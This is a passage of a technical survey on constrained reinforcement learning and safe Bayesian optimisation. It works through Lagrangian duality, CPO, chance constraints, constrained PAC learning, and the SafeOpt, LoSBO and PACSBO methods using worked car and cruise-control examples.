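where the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is a price per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. In the example, the fast route is then worth 10 − λ and the slow route 6. The learner always takes the fast route if λ is below 4 and always takes the slow one if λ is above 4. At exactly 4 it is indifferent.

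The highest value of the Lagrangian for a given price is the *dual function*, g(λ). Here it is

g(λ) = max(10 − λ, 6) + 0.2λ.

g(λ) is never lower than the true optimum, because the extra term in L is never negative for a policy that stays within the budget. This property is called *weak duality*. As λ rises, g falls from 10 to a minimum of 6.8 at λ = 4 and then increases. That minimum equals the best feasible return, a property called *strong duality*. The multiplier of 4 is what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a shadow price, the rate at which the optimum improves as the constraint is relaxed. For example, raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the best return by 0.4.

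Even the right penalty does not identify the right policy. At a penalty of 4, every mixture of the two routes earns the same penalised reward, so maximising that reward does not single out the 20% mixture. At 3.9 the car always takes the fast route, and at 4.1 it never does.

### Why alternating updates oscillate

Nobody knows the right price in advance, so *primal-dual* algorithms learn it. They alternate between improving the policy for the current price and adjusting the price according to the measured cost:

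λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d)).

The Lagrange multiplier rises when the policy's expected cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, at a rate set by the step size α. With α = 1 and a multiplier of 3.9, the car behaves as follows.

| Trip | Price before | Route | Cost minus budget | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | fast | +0.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 4.7 | slow | −0.2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | slow | −0.2 | 4.3 |
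| 4 | 4.3 | slow | −0.2 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | slow | −0.2 | 3.9 |

The cycle then repeats. Over many trips, the car takes the fast route one time in five, with an average reward of 6.8 and an average cost of 0.2, exactly as it should. But if the engineers stop training at any point and keep the current policy, the car will always take the same route.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is a general problem. An ordinary decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. If the constrained optimum has to randomise, at least two policies must have the same penalised return under the best penalty weights, and the algorithm switches between them. The paper proves that the switching behaviour as a whole satisfies the constraints in the long run with probability one, and that its average reward is within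 αB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest possible gap between a step's measured value and its requirement. The proof assumes that some policy meets every constraint by some margin and that the measurements are unbiased.

One remedy is to keep updating the Lagrange multipliers, the weights on the constraints, after training. The policy receives their current values as an extra input, which reflects past constraint violations. In a simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. Alternatively, the system can pick one of its past policies at random for each run, but if the policies are neural networks, it has to store all of them.

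The guarantee does not cover early trips. If the multiplier starts at 0, the car takes the fast route on its first five trips when α = 1 and on its first fifty when α = 0.1. The multiplier grows by α times the excess over the limit, so the car exceeds its limit by a total of 4/α minutes before the multiplier reaches 4. A smaller α therefore improves the long-run bound but increases the early excess. Learners that improve their policy gradually also react late. In one simulation by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the multiplier passed its threshold at about update 382,000, but the policy did not change until about update 390,000.

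### Strong duality and a policy with room to spare

Strong duality is not obvious for policies, because averaging two policies' action probabilities in every state does not generally average their returns. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) avoids this difficulty by averaging state-action frequencies instead. The set of frequencies that policies can produce is convex, so any average of two policies' frequencies is itself produced by some policy. Return and cost are linear in the frequencies, so that policy has the average return and the average cost of the original two.

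The best return is therefore a concave function of the budget d. In the example, it is 6 + 4d up to a budget of 1 and stays at 10 after that. Because of this shape, a straight line can touch the curve at the actual budget and stay on or above it everywhere else, and its slope is the best multiplier. The theorem assumes bounded rewards and *Slater's condition*, which requires a policy π̄ whose expected cost is strictly below the budget.

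Slater's condition also limits how large the multiplier can be. By strong duality, the best return J* equals g(λ*), which is at least as large as the Lagrangian of π̄:

J* ≥ J(π̄) + λ*(d − J_c(π̄)), and so λ* ≤ (J* − J(π̄)) / (d − J_c(π̄)).

For the car, π̄ can be the slow route. The bound is then (6.8 − 6)/(0.2 − 0) = 4, which happens to be the exact multiplier. If the budget were 0, no policy could stay strictly below it, and every multiplier from 4 upward would be optimal.

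With rewards between 0 and 1, two returns can differ by at most 1/(1−γ), so the multiplier is at most 1/((1−γ) × margin), where the margin is how far π̄'s expected cost is below the limit. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) uses this bound to choose a cap on the learned multiplier. At γ = 0.99 and a margin of 0.1, the cap would be 1,000, so a problem that is only just feasible may need a very large multiplier.

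According to the same paper, strong duality generally fails when the search is limited to policies with a particular parameterization, such as a neural network. Paternain and colleagues show that the duality gap is small if the network can closely approximate any policy. If its action probabilities are within ε of the target policy's in every state, its state-action frequencies are within ε/(1−γ) of the target's, but this bound grows to 100ε at γ = 0.99.

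The argument also relies on discounting. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) extend strong duality to long-run average rewards in finite *weakly communicating* processes. In such a process, every state can be reached from every other under some policy, except for states that the system eventually leaves for good under every policy. The frequencies no longer form a convex set in this setting, so the proof has to examine their geometry more closely.

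### When the cost in the model is wrong

Suppose the true cost of the fast route is 2 minutes instead of 1. The policy that takes it 20% of the time then has an expected cost of 0.4, twice its budget. Solving the linear programme with the wrong figure does not reveal the error. The correct policy would take the fast route 10% of the time and earn 6.4.

A primal-dual learner that measures the real cost would correct itself. Each fast trip would raise the Lagrange multiplier by 1.8 and each slow trip would lower it by 0.2, so the car would settle at one fast trip in ten. But it would exceed the cost limit before it settled, and the correction ends when the engineers freeze the policy.

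Errors in the cost estimates weaken the guarantee gradually. If every estimate is half the true cost, the expected cost can be at most twice the limit, whereas one unmodelled event can void a guarantee that something never happens. Errors in the transition probabilities are harder to assess, because they can change which states the system visits for the rest of the run. One response is to plan for a set of possible transition probabilities.

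### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted to train neural networks without the overspending that occurs while a price adjusts. Their algorithm, CPO, aims to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. The difficulty is that the cost of a new policy is unknown until the agent has tried it. CPO therefore estimates this cost from runs of the current policy πₖ and requires

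J_c(πₖ) + E[A_c(s,a)] / (1−γ) ≤ d.

The states in this expectation come from the current policy and the actions from the new one. The *cost advantage* A_c(s,a) is the extra cost of taking action a in state s instead of following the current policy. The estimate ignores that the new policy will visit different states. To limit the resulting error, CPO allows only policies in a *trust region*, where the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy is at most δ. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

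Achiam and colleagues prove that after such an update

J_c(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_c / (1−γ)²,

where ε_c is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. So even an exact update may exceed the budget, and the bound on the excess is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_c. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε_c is below about 0.07.

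A stricter update would include the error term in the constraint, so every policy would stay within the budget if the first one did. Achiam and colleagues did not use it because the steps would be too small in practice. The exact update in *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), which uses a different trust region, would also give zero violations from a safe start, but no one can compute it.

The practical version of CPO makes further approximations:

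- It replaces the return and the cost with linear functions of the network's parameters, and the divergence with a quadratic one.
- It uses estimates from sampled runs instead of true expectations.
- It shortens each step until the estimated constraint holds.
- If no step in the trust region appears feasible, it takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.
- It can add a safety margin to the cost, such as a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

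The proof does not cover this combination. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation at each update, but this is true only of the exact update.

Achiam and colleagues tested the practical version of CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the average cost near the limit in all the environments. A primal-dual algorithm with the same trust region usually ended up within the limit but often overshot or undershot it during training. With that algorithm, the cost for a four-legged robot in the circle task rose sharply at around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the penalty weight was slow to adjust. The plotted results are averages over 5 or 10 training runs, and in most environments they show the cost with the safety margin included.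 In a separate comparison of the true cost, CPO nearly met the limit without the margin, and adding the margin removed almost all of the remaining excess.

The experiments also included fixed penalties, with results much like those of the two-route example. For the four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to huge violations, while a penalty of 5 led to a policy that earned no reward. In more recent robot experiments by Oh and colleagues, the method that limited expected cost had more violations than the safety filters, though a cost budget above zero permits some violations.

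### Staying within the budget while learning

In this literature, "zero constraint violation" means that the expected cost never exceeds the budget. It does not mean that nothing unsafe ever happens.

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) trains with a slightly tighter constraint so that the final policy meets the original one despite the remaining optimisation error. The method assumes that some policy can meet the tighter constraint, and its guarantee does not cover the policies used during training.

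For zero violation during learning, it helps to know a strictly safe policy from the start. Suppose this policy has expected cost c̄ < d and no other policy can cost more than C. At the start of each run, the learner follows an experimental policy with probability q and the safe one otherwise. The expected cost is then at most (1−q)c̄ + qC, which stays within the budget if

q ≤ (d − c̄) / (C − c̄).

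If the car's designers know that the slow route costs 0 and the fast one at most 2, the car can try the fast route on 10% of trips from the first day. If measurements then show that the real cost is 1, it can raise the share towards 20%. The first step fails if the assumed maximum is wrong. The second relies on statistics, so it is safe only with high probability.

Without a known safe policy, the learner's first trial might exceed the budget. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that some algorithms avoid violations throughout learning, but only under certain assumptions.

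### Why an average does not protect a single run

The best policy in the two-route example meets the budget of 0.2, even though every fast trip costs five times as much.

If costs are never negative and average at most d, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of a run costing t or more is at most d/t. The average alone gives no tighter general bound. With a budget of 0.2, up to 20% of trips could cost at least 1 and up to 0.02% could cost at least 1,000. The budget sets no limit on the cost of the worst run. More data would not help, since a policy with rare disasters may satisfy the requirement exactly.

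The result of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues holds with probability one, but it applies only to the average over a single run that never ends. Any finite stretch of that run can exceed the limit.

Wachi and colleagues list a stricter formulation in which the total cost of a run must stay within the budget with probability 1. This is known as an *almost-sure* constraint. A *chance* constraint lies in between, allowing runs to exceed the budget with a limited probability. The stricter requirements reduce the car's return:

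| Requirement | Share of fast trips | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.2 | 20% | 6.8 |
| Cost above 0.2 on at most 10% of trips | 10% | 6.4 |
| Cost at most 0.2 on every trip | 0% | 6.0 |

They also make the problem harder to compute. With an expected-cost constraint and a policy that may randomise, the linear programme takes polynomial time to solve, meaning that the time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. McMahan explains that the other cases, which include chance constraints, almost-sure constraints, and even a single expected-cost constraint if the policy must be deterministic, are NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm is thought not to exist. With two constraints, just finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard.

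The difficulty comes from dividing a budget among possible futures. Suppose the car has an expected budget of 0.2 left at a junction that leads to either of two roads with equal probability. The budget could be 0.2 on each road, or 0.4 on one and zero on the other. With many possible next states, finding the best division is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. When the budget is zero, there is nothing to divide, so a program could compute the shield for the icy grid by simple elimination.

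McMahan's algorithm adds the remaining budget to the state and rounds the partial costs, so it has far fewer divisions to consider. In polynomial time it finds a policy that earns at least the best feasible return but may exceed the budget B by a small amount ε. For an almost-sure constraint, every run costs at most B + ε. For a chance constraint with limit δ, the probability of a cost above B + ε is at most δ + ε. McMahan proves this for finite problems with a fixed number of constraints, and the algorithm takes the environment model as given. A designer who cannot accept any excess has to accept a weaker guarantee on return instead. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this option for constraints that must hold at every moment of a run.

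### Constrained learning from samples

Constraints on averages also arise when a system learns from a fixed dataset and takes no actions at all. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, study this case. Their constrained risk problem is to choose a function φ that minimises

E₀[ℓ₀(φ(x), y)], subject to Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(φ(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ for each requirement i.

Here x is an input, y the correct answer and each ℓ a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the output is in some respect. Each expectation has its own data distribution, so one requirement might concern ordinary images and another images that an attacker has altered. The problem can also include *pointwise* requirements, which must hold for essentially every input instead of on average.

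The learner sees only samples from the unknown distributions. The theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning covers this situation without constraints. A class of functions is PAC learnable if, given enough samples, the learner can come within ε of the best possible loss with probability at least 1 − δ. Chamon and Ribeiro also require the learned function to be approximately feasible. It may exceed each average limit by at most ε, and it may violate the pointwise requirements on at most a fraction ε of the inputs.

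They prove that for bounded losses, any class that is learnable without constraints is also learnable with them. The number of samples needed from each distribution is proportional to

(D + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where D is the class's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible its functions are. This is the same rate as for unconstrained learning. Halving the tolerance ε takes four times as many samples.

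This result assumes that the learner can solve the constrained problem on its samples. For a neural network, even finding parameters that satisfy the constraints may be hard. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore solve the *empirical dual*. They form the Lagrangian

L̂(θ,μ) = average of ℓ₀ + Σ μᵢ (average of ℓᵢ − cᵢ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and the averages are over the samples. For given multipliers μ, the algorithm minimises L̂ over θ, which is ordinary training with a weighted loss. It then raises the multiplier of each violated constraint and lowers the others, but never below zero. Pointwise requirements have a separate multiplier for every sample.

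Strong duality usually fails for the network's parameters, but it holds for the original problem over a convex class of functions. If the network can approximate every function in that class, the dual solution is close to the solution of the original problem. The error has several parts:

- The sampling error ε affects both the main loss and the constraints, and shrinks with more data.
- The approximation error is ε₀ = (1 + ‖μ*‖₁) M ν, where ‖μ*‖₁ is the sum of the best multipliers for a slightly tightened problem (including those for pointwise requirements), M limits how fast a loss changes with the output, and ν is the largest gap between a function in the class and the network's closest imitation. It affects only the main loss.
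- The optimisation error depends on how well training minimises L̂, on the step size and on when the algorithm stops.

For example, if the multipliers sum to 4, M = 1 and ν = 0.01, then ε₀ is 0.05. A richer network can reduce this error, but more data cannot. Stricter requirements have larger multipliers and so increase the error.

The bound for the algorithm itself covers only the value of the Lagrangian, which combines loss and violation in one number. In the two-route example with a multiplier of 4, the Lagrangian is exactly 6.8 for both "always fast" and "always slow", although "always fast" breaks the budget fivefold. Chamon and Ribeiro exclude such exact ties in the class of functions by assuming that the main loss is strongly convex. They also assume that all losses are bounded and convex in the output, that some network meets slightly tightened constraints with room to spare, and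 that training gets close to the minimum of L̂ for every set of multipliers. A count of mistakes is not convex, so a convex loss has to replace it, and the bound then applies to that loss.

The sample sizes are also valid only if the samples are drawn independently from the distributions where the requirements must hold. Ten thousand video frames from one drive are not independent, because they share the same road, weather and driver. The data distribution plays much the same role as the environment model in a safety proof. If the distribution changes after training, the bound no longer applies. Even if it stays the same, an average can hide subgroups with much worse results.

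In their experiments, Chamon and Ribeiro updated the multipliers once per pass through the data instead of training the model to convergence before each update. They acknowledge that the convergence guarantee no longer holds for this version, but report good results. One task was to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. An unconstrained network's prediction changed for about 8% of test cases when the recorded gender was reversed. With a pointwise constraint, the prediction was insensitive to gender in over 99% of cases. The multipliers were largest for the training examples where the constraint was hardest to meet, and the top fifth contained noticeably more people who were non-white, born outside the US or married.

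In the other task, a network that classified pictures of clothing had a test accuracy of 93.5% but got every picture wrong after an attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.04. Training with a limit on the loss under attack made the network more robust but somewhat less accurate on unaltered pictures. The tests used only one type of attack, so a different one might do more damage.

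## Safe optimisation when the constraint function is unknown

Chamon and Ribeiro's learner uses samples collected before it starts, so it doesn't have to risk anything to get them. An engineer tuning a controller on a real machine must run the machine to collect each sample, and a bad setting may wreck it. Nobody knows beforehand which settings are bad, because the function that links a setting to its safety is unknown.

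*Bayesian optimisation* looks for the best setting in as few trials as possible. After each trial, it updates a statistical estimate of the unknown function and uses it to choose the next setting. In ordinary constrained Bayesian optimisation, only the final setting has to meet the constraint, and a violation during the search just wastes a trial. *Safe* Bayesian optimisation has to avoid violations during the search as well. It relies on an assumption about how irregular the unknown function can be, rather than on a model of the environment, so its safety guarantee depends on that assumption being correct.

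In an invented example, x is one adjustable setting of a car's cruise controller, and f(x) scores how well the car keeps its distance on a test drive. A score below the threshold h = 0 means the car came dangerously close to the one in front. Each test returns y = f(x) + ε, where ε is measurement noise. The engineers want the highest score, but every setting they try must satisfy f(x) ≥ h. Later versions of the problem put the constraint on functions separate from f. One test drive does not affect the next. According to *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), this absence of state transitions allows simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees than safe exploration in a Markov decision process.

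### A confidence band around the unknown function

The best-known algorithm for this problem is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It starts from an initial safe set, S₀, of one or more settings that the engineers already know to be safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies SafeOpt to small flying robots, using the controller's initial, safe parameters as S₀.

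SafeOpt estimates f by *Gaussian process regression*. This method needs a *kernel* k(x, x′), which specifies how closely related the scores of two settings are. A common choice is exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)). It equals 1 when the settings are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart, quickly if the length scale ℓ is short. After some trials, the estimate μ and its variance σ² are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

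σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

Here y lists the observed scores, K contains the kernel values between all pairs of tested settings, k(x) contains the kernel values between x and each tested setting, and λ is the assumed variance of the noise. Suppose the engineers test one setting and observe a score of 1.0, with λ = 0.01. The estimate at that setting is 1.0/1.01 = 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Far from the tested setting, the estimate returns to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

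Around the estimate SafeOpt draws a band, μ(x) ± βσ(x). The safety argument needs the true function to stay inside this band at every setting and after every trial, so β has to be larger than for an ordinary error bar at a single point. A formula that a program can evaluate directly appears in the work of Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*:

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

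The probability of failure that the engineers accept is δ. R describes the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. (One line of the paper counts the determinant term twice, which would give a wider band that is still valid.) Most analyses of SafeOpt use an older formula instead,

β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where γ, the maximum information gain, is the most that any choice of tests could have revealed about the function. It is hard to compute, and it tends to make the band wider.

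In both formulas, B is an upper bound on the function's *RKHS norm*. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that one can build from copies of the kernel. If f is a weighted sum of such copies, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), then

‖f‖² = Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The norm measures how irregular a function is relative to the chosen kernel. A single bump of height 2 has a norm of 2, and a function with many steep bumps has a much larger norm.

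For the single test drive, with R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the noise term is 3.7. If B = 2, then β = 5.7 and the band at the tested setting is 0.99 ± 0.57.

### Expanding the safe set

SafeOpt also assumes a known *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on the slope of f. If two settings are a distance d apart, their scores can differ by at most Ld. With ℓₜ(x) as the lower edge of the band (strictly, the highest lower edge so far), the safe set after each trial is

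Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ ∪ {x′ : ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in Sₜ₋₁}.

In the example, the lower edge is 0.99 − 0.57 = 0.42. The slope is at most 2, so every setting within 0.42/2 = 0.21 of the tested one becomes safe to try.

The algorithm then picks the next test from two groups of safe settings. *Potential maximisers* are settings whose upper edge is at least as high as the highest lower edge among the safe settings, so they might turn out to be the best. *Potential expanders* are settings where a good result could certify new settings as safe. SafeOpt tests the setting with the widest band across both groups.

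If f stays inside the band, then f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, so every certified setting is safe. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting during the run. The probability is over the measurement noise, and f is fixed. For this guarantee to hold, S₀ must be safe, f must belong to the kernel's function space with a norm of at most B, L must bound the slope of f, and the noise must satisfy its assumption. Under further conditions on the kernel, SafeOpt also converges to the best setting it can safely reach. It cannot cross an unsafe gap, so it cannot reach a better setting on the other side.

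### Tests with the wrong band

Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt that used a theoretically valid β. Programmers have set it to a constant instead, such as 2, 3 or 4. To find out how often such a band fails, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and simulated 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy observations for each. With β = 2, the band missed the function somewhere for 2,727 datasets in 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 3,882. A spread that large means that the band failed almost always for some functions and hardly ever for others. (As described, the observations covered only a quarter of the interval on which the check was made, which probably raised the number of failures.)

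A band that misses the function does not always lead to an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. They set the threshold slightly below the test function's average value and the slope bound 10% above its steepest slope. On one test function, they ran each version 10,000 times:

- With β = 2, 2,862 runs included a violation.
- With the formula for β and the correct norm of 10, there were no violations.
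- With the formula and an understated norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs included a violation.

They had chosen δ = 0.01, which allows about 100 runs with a violation.

The same figures appear in their comparison of 100 functions as the results for the worst function. "Final performance" in the table is how far the chosen setting gets from the threshold towards the best possible score.

| Version | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs with a violation, average | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
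|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 28.62% | 3.95% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 | 13.38% | 0.86% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The averages are much lower than the worst case, and at a norm bound of 2.5 the average is below the permitted 1%. But the guarantee sets a limit of 1% for each function that meets the assumptions, and an engineer with one machine faces a single function without knowing whether it is one of the bad ones. Fiedler and colleagues accept that SafeOpt with a constant β has worked well on real robots, but conclude that it gives cautious behaviour in practice rather than a hard constraint.

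A wrong kernel can cause violations too. In another test, the regression used a length scale four times too long, and 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function included a violation. (The paper also gives a rate of 12.57% over all runs. The two figures are inconsistent, as an average cannot exceed the worst case.)

### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

The algorithm needs a numerical value for B before the first trial. It cannot find B by testing different values, because a value that is too low could cause the violation that B is meant to prevent.

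What engineers know about a machine does not give them an upper bound on the norm. They may know, for instance, that the score never exceeds 5, but for a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the function's highest value is only a lower bound on the norm. Formulas that compute the norm from finitely many measured points also give only lower bounds. For many common kernels, the norm can be written as a sum over the function's frequencies, with a heavy weight on the high ones, so a ripple too small to show up in any measurement can account for most of the norm.

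Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a concrete upper bound, except in trivial cases. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) repeat the conclusion for control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. In their view, assuming that f belongs to the function space is harmless in most cases, but assuming a known bound on its norm is a severe limitation. Much of statistical learning theory needs only the first assumption, which may be why the problem received little attention.

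Choosing a very large B to be safe can prevent the algorithm from trying new settings. The band widens with B, and if its lower edge falls below the threshold even at the tested setting, the algorithm cannot certify any others. In the cruise control example, B = 2 gave a lower edge of 0.42. With B = 10, β rises to 13.7 and the lower edge falls to 0.99 − 1.37 = −0.38. The algorithm can then only repeat the test, and if the average result stays at 1.0, a second test is just enough to raise the lower edge above zero. With B = 100, it would need 109 tests of the same setting before it could try another. The table shows the same effect: even with the correct norm, 30% of runs never got started, and doubling the bound raised this to 68%. Without a way to judge the norm, an engineer can't tell whether a given B is too small to guarantee safety or larger than necessary.

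### Using only the slope and a noise bound

Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), removes the norm from the safety argument altogether. It assumes that the noise never exceeds a known bound E, and it certifies settings directly from each observation:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ ∪ {x : yₜ₋₁ − E − L·d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ h}.

If the safety threshold is 0, the slope is at most 2, the noise is at most 0.1 and the observed score is 1.0, then the true score at the tested setting is at least 0.9. The score can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so every setting within 0.9/2 = 0.45 is safe. From the same observation, the SafeOpt band certified settings within a distance of 0.21 with B = 2 and nothing with B = 10.

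The proof is by induction. All settings in S₀ are safe by assumption. If a later trial at xₜ certifies a new setting x, then

f(x) ≥ f(xₜ) − L·d(xₜ, x) ≥ yₜ − E − L·d(xₜ, x) ≥ h.

The first step uses the slope bound, the second the noise bound and the third the definition of the safe set. The result holds with certainty, not just with high probability. The Gaussian process helps choose the next test, but the proof does not use it, so a wrong kernel or a wrong β can only make the search less efficient.

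However, both bounds have to be correct. If the true slope bound is 3, the observation justifies a distance of only 0.9/3 = 0.30. At 0.45, the score could be as low as 0.9 − 1.35 = −0.45, which is below the threshold. Normally distributed noise has no finite bound, so a designer who assumes one is ignoring rare extreme measurements.

False alarms can occur even when the noise bound is correct. A setting whose true score is just above 0 is safe, but noise may push the observed score below 0 and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E where this matters, which reduces the certified distance in the example from 0.45 to 0.40.

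In their tests, LoSBO never violated the safety constraint, almost always managed to start exploring and achieved the highest final performance. The theorem already guaranteed the lack of violations, because they computed the slope bound from the test functions, which an engineer could not do with an unknown function. Their more useful finding is that LoSBO explores well when the slope bound is good. SafeOpt's proof of convergence no longer applies, and they suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some unusual functions.

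LoSBO has to divide the range of settings into a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three settings to tune. But its safe set is a union of balls around S₀ and the tested settings, so a program can search each ball separately without a grid. LoS-GP-UCB, a variant that does this, performed only slightly worse than LoSBO in one dimension, and Fiedler and colleagues ran it on test functions with up to ten inputs.

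Whether the slope is easier to bound than the norm depends on the application. Fiedler and colleagues argue that the slope is easy to interpret as the sensitivity of the result to the setting, and that engineers can derive a bound from physics or detailed simulations. They can't estimate the slope on the real machine, because those tests would already have to be safe.

### Estimating the norm from data

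In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object that the slope and the noise bound are usually unknown too. They keep SafeOpt's band but try to learn B during the search. Their method generates many random functions that fit the observations so far, up to noise, and vary freely elsewhere. The norm of each function is known, and the average of these norms, plus a margin for sampling error, serves as a lower limit for B. A neural network supplies the first guess for B, and the algorithm raises the guess if it is below that limit.

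For test functions with a true norm of 1, the limit was 5.71 after 5 observations, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The estimate therefore starts well above the true norm and gets closer to it with more data. In a trial on a real Furuta pendulum, which a rotating arm keeps upright, the algorithm had no failures in 15 samples.

The theorem states that B is at least the true norm with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the unknown function. The data cannot confirm this assumption, because a function may look smooth at the tested settings and have a narrow spike elsewhere. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that some functions violate it. They did not prove that the complete algorithm is safe, leaving that for later work.

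That proof appeared in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025). The paper's algorithm takes the norms of m random functions, discards some of the largest as outliers and sets B to the largest that remains, or to a neural network's estimate if that is higher. The number it may discard depends on γ, the accepted probability that B is too low (not the information gain of the earlier formula), and on κ, the accepted probability of an unlucky draw of random functions. With the paper's values of m = 1,000, γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, it can discard almost 80. By the safety theorem, with confidence 1 − κ, all tests in a run are safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ).

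With δ = 0.01 this is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. The guarantee allows a violation in about 11% of runs, compared with 1% for SafeOpt with a correct norm. In return, the user doesn't have to guess the norm. The actual error rate may be much lower, since the estimate was too low for only two of the 200 random functions in a test.

The theorem requires the norm of the unknown function f to be a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues discuss this assumption openly. The real function is fixed and nobody can sample from a real-world distribution of such functions, so the assumption amounts to a prior belief about f. The 200 test functions were also random sums of kernels, which favoured the method. In the proof, each step keeps the smaller of the old and new values of B, so the algorithm never raises an estimate that is too low.

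The algorithm also estimates the norm separately for small regions around the tested settings. A single norm for the whole range has to cover the most irregular part, which is often unsafe and therefore of no interest. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its deviation from the target by a factor a at every step. After 100,000 steps, a = 0.9999 has reduced a deviation of 1 to about 0.00005, whereas a = 1.0001 has increased it to about 22,000. A function that measures the final deviation is therefore nearly flat on the stable side and extremely steep just beyond it. LoSBO has the same problem, because a single slope bound that covers the unstable side would shrink the certified distances to almost nothing.

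The experiments used six simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a four-legged "ant" walk. A standard algorithm first trained a policy for each task. Tokmak and colleagues then altered the task, for example by adding wind to a lunar landing, and the safe optimiser had to learn a correction to the policy. Their method improved every policy without violating the safety constraint. SafeOpt often violated the constraint when given a small norm bound, including by crashing landers, and mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early when given a large one. On the real pendulum, the new method improved the controller over 30 safe tests.

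### Limiting how often violations happen

If some violations are tolerable, a method can drop the assumptions about the constraint function's shape. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents a method that limits the share of unsafe trials in a run of T trials to a chosen rate α. Online conformal prediction adjusts the width of uncertainty intervals according to how often past ones have been wrong. The paper's version widens the intervals after an unsafe trial and narrows them after a safe one.

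The algorithm keeps a running score e of excess violations:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + η(vₜ − a),

where vₜ is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is a step size and a is a target slightly stricter than α. While e is between 0 and 1, β is the number of standard deviations within which a normal variable falls with probability e. If e is 0 or less, β is 0. If e reaches 1, β becomes infinite and only the initial safe set remains.

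Suppose the engineers allow 10 unsafe trials in 100, with η = 1 and e = 0 at the start. The formula then gives a stricter target of a = 0.081. At first β is 0, so the algorithm adds no margin to its estimate. If the first trial is unsafe, e rises to 0.92 and β to about 1.75. If the second is unsafe too, e rises to 1.84, and the algorithm returns to known safe settings for the next 11 trials.

The guarantee holds because an unsafe trial can only happen while e is below 1, so e can never exceed 1 + η(1 − a), which is 1.92 here. At the end of the run, e equals the number of unsafe trials minus 100a, where 100a is 8.08. The number of unsafe trials must therefore be below 1.92 + 8.08 = 10, whatever the function looks like.

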